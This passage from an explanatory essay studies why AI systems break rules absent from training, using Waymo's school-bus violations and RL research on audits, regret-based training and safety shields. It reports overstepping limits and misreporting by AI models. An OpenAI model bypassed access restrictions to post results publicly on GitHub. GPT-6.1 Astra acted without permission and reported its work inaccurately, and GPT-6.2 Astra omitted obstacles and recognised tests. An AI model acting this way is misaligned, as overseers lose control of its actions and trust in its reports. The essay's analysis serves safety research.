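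The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the behaviour, issued between September 25 and November 14, and of no collisions. Its software update stopped cars from prioritizing keeping out of the way over staying put for a school bus. Waymo installed the update across its fleet between November 5 and November 17, and its safety board decided on a recall on December 2. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) quotes a statement in which Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, described the recall as voluntary.

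The fix did not end the violations. Austin's school district had counted at least 19 by early December. School Bus Fleet reported that five of them came after Waymo assured the district in a November 5 letter that software updates were in place. Waymo was still installing the update for the next twelve days, so some of those five cars may have been running the old software, but that can't explain incidents in 2026.

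*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary NTSB account, describes one of those incidents, which happened on January 12. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin. It then sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles, all ordinary passenger cars, also passed the bus during that stop.

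This time a person made the immediate error. The software's question suggests that it had not determined whether the rule applied, and a better perception system might not have needed to ask. But asking for help is a sensible response to uncertainty, whereas the apple agent walked confidently over the crate. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. It is also investigating a later incident in Austin, on March 25, that Audacy reported.

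On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had improved its cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March 2026. However, police don't cite every violation, and Waymo's first known case, in September 2025, led to no citation.

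NHTSA also wants to establish what caused the incidents after the fix, which may have had different causes. In one case that NHTSA described to Waymo in December 2025, the car came out of a side street on the right of the bus, turned left in front of it, close to children who were getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side. That is an unusual angle for approaching a school bus, so a gap in training could explain the incident, but so could a hidden stop arm, a perception error or the conflict that Waymo described.

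### The model that posted in public

Investigators can trace what each part of a driving system did, but the inner workings of a language-model agent are harder to reconstruct. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes an internal model built to work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI had it work on a public benchmark, a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a significant improvement. The model had instructions to post the results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's instructions asked for submissions on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model bypassed restrictions meant to block outside access and submitted its work on GitHub.

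The rule was written plainly in the prompt, and the restrictions were supposed to enforce it. The behaviour was also highly competent. OpenAI established that its existing evaluations had not captured failures like this one, but tests and training can cover different situations, and OpenAI doesn't describe how many training tasks included a private instruction that contradicted public ones.

Several explanations fit the account. The model may have followed the contest's instructions because it treated them as more specific, which would make this a conflict between two written rules. It may also have lost track of the Slack instruction. OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs, and that training them to remember kept their behaviour consistent with those instructions for longer. Because the added training helped, this finding is the best evidence in the case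 for a gap in training. But the finding is general, and OpenAI published no figures for it and doesn't connect it to the GitHub submission.

Or training may have rewarded finishing tasks so consistently that the model kept going when it should have stopped. Earlier models had given up on the GitHub submission when they couldn't get past the restrictions. This suggests that they too had set out to submit publicly, and that the restrictions had hidden their failure to follow the Slack instruction. If so, the new model was better at getting past obstacles but not necessarily worse at following rules.

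It is also unclear whether the model was aware of the Slack rule when it broke it. In a separate incident, the same model told the user, and wrote in its reasoning, that it was working around a security check. It had clearly recognised the restriction, so that incident is an example of the knowing-doing gap rather than a failure of recognition. OpenAI reports no comparable statement for the GitHub submission.

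### The model that did not stop to ask

In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In internal tests, the model sometimes continued with a task without asking for permission and did not always report accurately what it had done. These accounts come from a Wall Street Journal article based on an interview with Jain, not from a technical report, so they include no failure rates or descriptions of individual tests.

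Jain also described a trade-off. The model had become less prone to "laziness", meaning that it gave up less often when a task became difficult, but according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI had to balance this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. Two training histories could produce that result. If nearly every hard task in training rewarded persistence and hardly any called for stopping to ask, the rule about permission would rarely have applied. If many tasks did call for stopping to ask, but training rewarded completion more than restraint, the rule would have applied often but been outweighed by the reward for completion. The model's behaviour might look the same from outside in both cases.

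When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it had not yet determined what caused the regression and planned to investigate, as Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported. A regression means that an earlier model had done better at staying within scope, so OpenAI's training had taught this behavior before. The company has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to OpenAI's safety documentation, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. The documentation also records more signs that the model could tell when it was being tested, which makes the similar scores harder to interpret.

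### The four questions applied

| Case | Where the rule stood | Did training or design cover the situation? | Did the system recognise it? | Was the behaviour competent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, March 2018 | In the planning software, as a rule to avoid objects on the car's path | Only partly in the design; training data unknown | No, it never classified the woman as a pedestrian | No, it mispredicted her path until too late |
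| Waymo, autumn 2025 (Waymo's explanation) | In state law and in the software's response to school buses | School buses yes; the conflict with another feature perhaps not | It responded to the bus but wrongly calculated that it was in the way | Mostly; it drove smoothly but with the wrong priority |
| Waymo, January 12, 2026 | As above | At least partly, since the car stopped and asked for help | Uncertain; the human assistant gave the wrong answer | Yes, until it acted on that answer |
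| OpenAI's long-horizon model | In the prompt, backed by access restrictions | Existing evaluations missed it; training unknown | Unknown | Yes, highly |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | In limits on what it could do without permission; exact wording unpublished | Internal tests did; training unknown | Unknown | Apparently, though its reports were unreliable |

The two OpenAI cases remain the more plausible candidates, mainly because so much about them is unknown. OpenAI could settle part of the question by counting the training tasks that the model could finish only by doing something its instructions forbade. It could then check how often the model faced that choice and what reward followed. A count near zero would mean the rule had almost never come up in training. If there were thousands of such tasks and the model had often earned more reward by breaking the rule, the problem would be the rewards.

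## How can a rule be made to hold in cases training lacks, and how is that tested?

Before deployment, a designer can find rules that never came up in training by comparing the reward code with the training logs, but making those rules hold is harder. Some remedies change the training so that the rules come up, and others leave the policy unchanged and add an external safeguard.

### Auditing the reward code

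The audit starts with a list of every branch in the reward code. The apple world has three: +1 for an apple, -10 for a crate and 0 for anything else. The designer then counts how often each branch ran during training and marks any that never or almost never ran. In the original apple world, the crate branch never ran.

If training does include crates, a low count alone doesn't show that the agent has learned to avoid them. The designer should also count the steps on which the agent stood next to a crate, and compare early training with late training. The figures below are invented and cover three training runs of 100,000 episodes each.

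| Training grids | Steps next to a crate | Collisions in the first 10,000 episodes | Collisions in the last 10,000 episodes | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No crates | 0 | 0 | 0 | The rule never came up |
| Crates only at the end of an empty passage | 35 | 0 | 0 | The agent had almost no chance to break the rule |
| Crates on the way to apples | 60,000 | 2,900 | 4 | The agent learned the rule but could forget it |

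Even these counts can miss a rare combination of circumstances. The agent that followed the wrong partner around the coloured spheres would probably have passed the audit, because it had encountered penalties, but hardly ever with a partner present. A designer can count each combination separately, but ten yes-or-no circumstances make 1,024 combinations.

Software engineers run a similar check called code coverage, in which a tool records which lines and branches of a program ran during its tests. *Assessing and Accelerating Coverage in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adapts the hardware-testing version of this check. It notes that developers usually judge whether training is complete by the reward per episode, which can look perfect even if a branch of the reward code has never run. The paper's measure is only a "pseudo" coverage. A higher value is better, but it doesn't give the share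 of possible situations that training has covered.

The analogy with software has a limit. If a branch of an ordinary program runs once and gives the right output, the program will give that output again for the same input. Running the crate branch once shows that the reward code works in the same way, but the designer cares about the policy. In the fork example, a single collision reduced the probability of the short path only from 0.953 to 0.951. A count above zero therefore rules out the worst case, in which the branch never runs, but it doesn't show that the agent has learned the rule.

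### Adding the missing cases

The obvious remedy is to put crates in the training grids. Experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest roughly what share of levels would need them. They trained agents in three grid worlds, controlling the share of generated levels in which the true goal and a proxy goal required different behaviour. With ordinary random sampling, agents in two of the worlds pursued the proxy when those levels made up less than about 10% of training. In the third, where a mouse had to learn to go to the cheese rather than to a dish that usually lay with it, about 1% was enough. The 2% that helped in CoinRun lies between these figures.

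Their first theorem shows why training can fail to rule out the proxy when only a small share of levels distinguish it from the intended goal. Suppose returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a share α of the training levels distinguish the two goals. A policy that pursues the proxy perfectly loses at most 1 on each of those levels and nothing on the rest, so its average return is within α of the best possible. If training can stop at any policy within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, it may stop at this one. For example, if 1% of levels distinguish the goals and training ends 2% short of the optimum, the average return can't show whether the policy pursues the proxy.

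The penalty for hitting a crate equals the reward for ten apples, so crates might need to appear in a smaller share of the levels than cheese did. Raising the penalty further to make up for rarer crates could discourage the agent from moving. In the lava world of *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022), reaching the goal earned 10 points and stepping in lava lost 1,000. An ordinary agent trained there mostly learned not to move.

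An agent trained on many examples may still fail when the same objects are arranged in new ways. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, trained agents to convergence on 5 × 5 grids that each had one goal and one lava cell. After training on 1,000 grids, a standard deep Q-network still walked into lava on some new ones. Kenton and colleagues mention earlier work in similar worlds where 10,000 training grids made perfect generalization possible.

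The audit helps with rules that somebody wrote down, but it can't find a hazard that appears nowhere in the code, such as the lava in Lavaland, so the designer also has to think of those cases. Felix and Yanase (2026), in *Robot Generalization Beyond Volume*, argue that collecting more data from the same people only slowly reduces the number of situations missing from it, while independent contributors add situations the original team would never have met. Their argument is plausible, but their company is building a platform for such contributions, and they present the benefit for real robots as a hypothesis still to be tested.

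### Choosing training levels by regret

If the generator produces crates rarely, the training algorithm can look for those levels and repeat them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues do this with *regret*, the difference between the best possible return on a level and the return the agent gets there:

$$G^R(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - V^R(\pi;\theta)$$

Ignoring the discount, the best return at the fork is 1 and an agent that runs over the crate gets -9, so its regret is 10. On a familiar grid without crates, a well-trained agent's regret is close to 0. An algorithm that prioritizes high-regret levels will therefore keep choosing the crate level until the agent learns to go around the crate. In theory, if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its return is within ε of the best on any mixture of the available levels, however rare some of them were in training.

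One of the two methods tested samples levels from the generator, estimates the agent's regret on each and stores those with the highest estimates for further training. The other, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to stored levels. When the cheese was usually in the corner, every version of both methods taught the mouse to find it elsewhere even when only 1% of training levels were deciding levels. Random sampling needed 10%. The best version combined ACCEL with a program that calculated the exact best return for each level. It succeeded at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

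In most applications nobody can calculate the best possible return, so the algorithm has to estimate it, for example by using the agent's highest return so far on that level. This estimate can fail badly. If the agent has run over the crate every time, its highest and current returns are both -9, so the estimated regret is 0 and the algorithm discards the level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues saw a related failure in Keys and Chests, where agents seldom achieved a high return on the deciding levels by chance, and ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than random sampling.

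Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, found another weakness. On some levels no agent can reduce its regret further, for example because it has to choose between two corridors before it can see which one holds a crate. Once these levels have the highest regret, the algorithm selects only them, and the agent stops improving on levels where it still could. With their method, ReMiDi, the agent continues learning past this point.

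None of this helps if the generator never makes a crate, unless the algorithm can add one. ACCEL worked even when the generator made no deciding levels, provided its edits could create them. In the apple world, somebody would have to include "place a crate" among the permitted edits. A designer who thought of that could also add crates to the generator, so the advantage of regret is that the designer no longer has to guess how many crates are enough.

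### Finding out which goal was meant

Another approach is to find several goals that fit the training data and identify the right one later. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, do this with an algorithm called ACE. After ordinary training with the coin at the end of the level, their agent explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere and received no reward there. ACE compared images from these levels with rewarded and unrewarded images from training, and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person could then look at a typical high-scoring image for each and pick the correct function. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps on the chosen function.

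| Agent | Test levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Script that always moves right | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, maximising the average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose the candidate | 71.70% |

The script's score matters most for interpreting the others, since an agent that ignores the coin still runs into it more than half the time. The standard agent scored less than 4 points above the script, and the best ACE agent scored 16 points above it but missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. The algorithm is proprietary and Armstrong works for a company, Aligned AI, so outsiders can't easily check the result.

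The method also had an easier task than the crate problem. The coin and the end wall were both visible whenever the agent earned its reward, so both candidates could be inferred from the training data. Training without crates gives no evidence that they carry a ten-point penalty. If some method did propose both "crates are harmless" and "crates carry a penalty of 10", averaging them would give a penalty of 5, enough to make the agent take the longer route. A person could also resolve the question with one answer, as long as the system knew to ask about crates.

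Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, used a language model to identify cases missing from training. They trained a simulated mouse in mazes with the cheese in a region around the top right corner. Two thirds of the way through training, they paused and gave GPT-4 Turbo 300 recordings of the mouse's behaviour. In 80% of their queries, GPT-4 Turbo's response identified that the training could not distinguish going to the cheese from going to that region. The suggested change was to move the cheese.

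The experimenters then recorded the mouse in mazes with the cheese placed anywhere, and asked GPT-4 which recording it preferred in each of 1,800 pairs. GPT-4 tended to favour the second recording, so they asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the answers. They trained a reward model on these preferences and used it in place of the original reward for the rest of the training, which returned to the original mazes. The new agents found randomly placed cheese more often for seven of the region sizes. They did no better for three others, including the smallest region, where the cheese's location never varied enough to separate the two goals.

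One would expect that exception from the invariance argument. The argument doesn't fit the case exactly, because the learned reward scored individual steps and could have changed behaviour in other ways. But the exception suggests that rewriting the crate penalty with a language model's help would achieve little on crate-free grids. GPT-4's diagnosis looks more useful than its reward model. Nait El Barj and Sautory assumed that nobody could change the training mazes, but a designer who can change them could follow GPT-4's suggestion directly.

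### Blocking the dangerous move

A guard can stop a policy from breaking a rule that the policy never learned. Kenton and colleagues tested two guards on their lava grids. One was an ensemble of nine networks, trained separately from different starting weights, which chose the move with the highest average value. The other was a classifier trained on stored examples of moves that had and had not led into lava. If the classifier rated the agent's preferred move too dangerous, the agent tried its next choice, and if no move passed, the episode ended.

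Both guards significantly reduced the number of new grids on which the agent entered lava. But with more than 100 training grids, the agent with the classifier solved fewer new grids than the unguarded agent, probably because the classifier blocked too many safe moves. In CoinRun, ensembles of five agents did not significantly reduce deaths in lava. The fatal move on a grid comes one step before the lava, whereas in CoinRun it is a jump made several steps before the agent lands, and by the time the agent is about to land, it is too late to choose differently.

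In CoinRun, the ensemble's disagreement still helped to predict whether the agent was about to fall, so an agent could use it to call for human help. The signal was strongest after training on only 10 levels and one step ahead, which leaves a person very little time to react. It was weaker with more training levels or longer warnings.

Neither guard would be reliable for crates. The classifier needs examples of collisions, and training without crates has none. An ensemble works only if its members disagree, and they may all make the same mistake. Nine copies of the small colour-based policy that valued a purple crate at half an apple could do this. Training fixes their weight on red at 2, but their weights on blue keep random starting values, say between -0.5 and 0.5. The crate's logit then lies between 0.75 and 1.25 in every copy, so all nine wrongly step onto it with similar probabilities,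 between 0.68 and 0.78.

Shperberg and colleagues built a simpler guard that doesn't need to generalize. Whenever the agent makes a catastrophic move, the program stores the move and the situation in a table and blocks that move in that situation from then on. Most episodes in their test world had no lava. Where lava appeared, 94% of it was red, 5% blue and 1% purple, and each combination of lava type and place counted as a separate danger.

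The agent with the table never repeated a mistake and quickly learned the best route, while all the other algorithms repeated at least one mistake within 200 episodes. Ten agents sharing a table reached the best policy about ten times faster than ten with separate tables. But the table can't prevent the first step into purple lava on each new tile, and it relies on someone telling the agent which move caused the catastrophe. It is therefore useful for a fleet that can tolerate one accident of each kind, but it is a poor remedy when a rule must hold the first time.

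A shield written from the rule can block the first collision, but stopping the agent may leave it stuck. In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) trained an agent on a small grid and then put four new obstacles across its usual path. Without a shield, the agent ran into them. With a shield that replaced each unsafe move with "stop", it stayed safe but never reached the goal. Their own shield used a model of the world to simulate the shielded agent's possible moves, then adjusted the values of those moves based on the results. When this shield checked one step further ahead, the agent found a new route without retraining, on average about 6% longer than the best one.

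This is close to what the apple agent needs, because the shielded agent went round obstacles that were missing from the original grid. However, Jin and colleagues in effect gave the shield the obstacles' locations, and its guarantee depends on the designer supplying a correct model of which moves are safe and a safe fallback for every situation.

In *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) trained a shield instead. Each episode has a budget for the cost of unsafe events. A group of networks estimates the future cost of each move. If the highest estimate for a move exceeds the remaining budget, the shield makes the agent less likely to choose it. In one test, the obstacles, which had been near the centre in training, were placed at the edges. The agent couldn't see them and had to work out their positions from earlier episodes.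 The shield cut the average cost from 1.66 to 0.87 and raised the average return from 0.62 to 0.90.

The shield exceeded its budget mainly when the budget was close to zero. A ban on crates is a budget of zero, so the crate rule falls where the shield is weakest. The shield also never forbids a move completely, and Kwon and colleagues state that their mathematical result does not guarantee safety over a whole episode.

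Using a shield during training can prevent a rule from being triggered when it otherwise would have been. If the shield blocks every collision, the -10 penalty never enters an update, and the policy may head straight for crates once somebody removes the shield. Subtracting points for each blocked attempt would avoid this, and the audit would show whether it had worked.

### When the policy and its guard fail together

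All these guards work only if they detect the danger. If the program that reads the grid labels a crate as floor, a shield that uses the same labels will allow the move. Wrong predictions disabled the avoidance rule in Uber's test car in much the same way.

How much a guard adds therefore depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the policy. Suppose a policy avoids the crates it recognises but fails to recognise 5% of them, and its shield also misses 5%. If their errors are independent, both miss only 0.25% of crates. If they share image-processing layers and miss the same crates, both miss 5%, and the shield prevents nothing. A guard's errors are more likely to be independent if it has its own source of information, such as a radio tag on every crate.

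A detector for unfamiliar situations can have the same problem, even though it only has to detect that an object is new. Felix and Yanase propose that a robot should stop or hand over to a human operator in such situations, but their detector would use the same internal representation as the policy. If that representation makes a purple crate look much like a red apple, the policy will approach the crate and the detector will not flag it. They present this as a design and do not test it.

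A shield could also block moves by default and allow only those onto cells that it confidently identifies as floor or apple. It would then stop the agent at anything it couldn't identify, and would fail only when it mistook a crate for floor or an apple. But it would also stop the agent from crossing a harmless rug. The approach also requires that stopping be safe, which it isn't for an agent sliding on ice or in mid-air.

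### Holding out objects and rules

These remedies need to be tested on cases that were truly missing from training, but many published tests change less than that. For example, *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a standard test in which the goal and the lava stay in fixed places during training and move afterwards, so the agent is already familiar with lava. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers more than 100 ways of training agents, each tested in more than 250 environments outside the training range. This breadth lets researchers look for patterns that link training to later behaviour, but even this many environments may leave out the cases needed to test an untriggered rule.

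| Left out of training | Example | A pass is evidence that the agent can |
|---|---|---|
| Layouts | Crates in new positions | Avoid a familiar hazard anywhere on the grid |
| Wordings | "Stay off crates" instead of "don't touch crates" | Understand a familiar rule in new words |
| Object types | Penalties for barrels in training, crates in the test | Apply a familiar kind of ban to a new object |
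| Rules | Only bans in training, "at most two crates per episode" in the test | Follow a new kind of rule |

Only the last two rows test the purple crate problem. A designer could invent 30 kinds of forbidden object, train with 24 of them and test on the other 6, then repeat this with different groups until each kind has been left out of training once. The agent would get the rule about the new objects in the form the real system will use, such as a sentence, a shield or reward code that a planner can run. Each test level should put the object on the shortest route to an apple, because an agent with no reason to touch it could pass without using the rule. Some levels should contain harmless new objects, to catch agents that avoid anything unfamiliar.

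The designer should report competence and compliance as separate numbers. An agent that collects eleven apples and hits one crate gets the same total score, 1, as an agent that collects one apple and hits no crates. In Shperberg and colleagues' experiment, the only algorithm with a lower rate of mistakes than the table had learned to stay almost still. In one of Kwon and colleagues' tests, which used a simulated running robot, the shield cut the average cost by 81% and the return by 39%. Whether that is an improvement depends on the application, and a combined score would hide the trade-off.

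The test also needs a comparison, as the script that always moved right showed in CoinRun. For crates, the designer can run the same agent on the same levels with each crate shown as plain floor, and still count collisions. Suppose the agent hits 30% of visible crates. Hitting 95% of invisible ones would mean that seeing a crate clearly changes its behaviour, while hitting 31% would mean that its routes mostly happen to miss the crates. The designer can also run a second agent that trained without the rule but can see the crates. Comparing the two shows whether the first agent avoids crates because of the rule or because they look like walls.

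### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose the agent passes n test levels without touching a crate. If its true rate of violations is p and the trials are independent, the probability of a clean result is (1 - p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

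With 300 clean trials the bound on the violation rate is 1%, and with 3,000 it is 0.1%. An agent that met 10,000 crates in use could hit up to 100 of them, on average, and still be consistent with the 300 clean trials. A single violation in n trials raises the bound from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the designer would need about 475 trials to support the same 1%. The designer has to fix the number of trials in advance, because testing until a clean run of 300 turns up will eventually produce one even from a much worse agent.

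Only trials in which the agent could have broken the rule count towards n. If crates appear in 1% of 300 test levels, the designer has about three relevant trials, and the exact bound is 63%. Repeating one level 300 times with an agent that always makes the same moves counts as one trial.

What counts as a trial also depends on what the designer wants to generalise about. Three hundred levels with purple crates support a claim about purple crates in similar levels. For a claim about new kinds of object, each kind is one trial. If the agent avoids all six held-out kinds in every level, it could still fail on as many as 39% of other kinds, and bringing that bound below 10% would take 29 kinds without a failure. These bounds assume that the kinds tested are a random sample of those the agent will meet, which a list one designer thought up rarely is. Each training run is likewise one trial of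 the training method, so 300 trials without a failure on one network are little evidence about the next network trained by that method.

The bound holds only for the distribution that produced the test levels. It doesn't cover grey crates, crates in poor light or an opponent who looks for weak points. KataGo would have passed a test on random games from its ordinary play, but attackers trained a program to find positions where KataGo failed.
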